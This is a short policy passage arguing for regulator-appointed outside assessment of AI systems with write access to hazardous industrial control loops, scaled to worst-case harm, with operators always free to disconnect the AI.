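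Mandatory outside assessment seems justified where the AI can write to a control loop and a failure could kill people outside the site, but excessive where the worst outcome is a spoiled batch. The assessment should cover the specific installation, including the containment layer, the reactor and the AI's permissions, because certifying the AI model alone would bring most of the burden and few of the benefits. The regulator should appoint the assessor and collect the fee so that the operator cannot choose a lenient one.

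The shortage of experts is a good reason to begin with the most dangerous sites, but not to let those sites assess themselves. To address the objection about delay, the rule itself should state that an operator never needs permission to disconnect the AI and return to the conventional loop.
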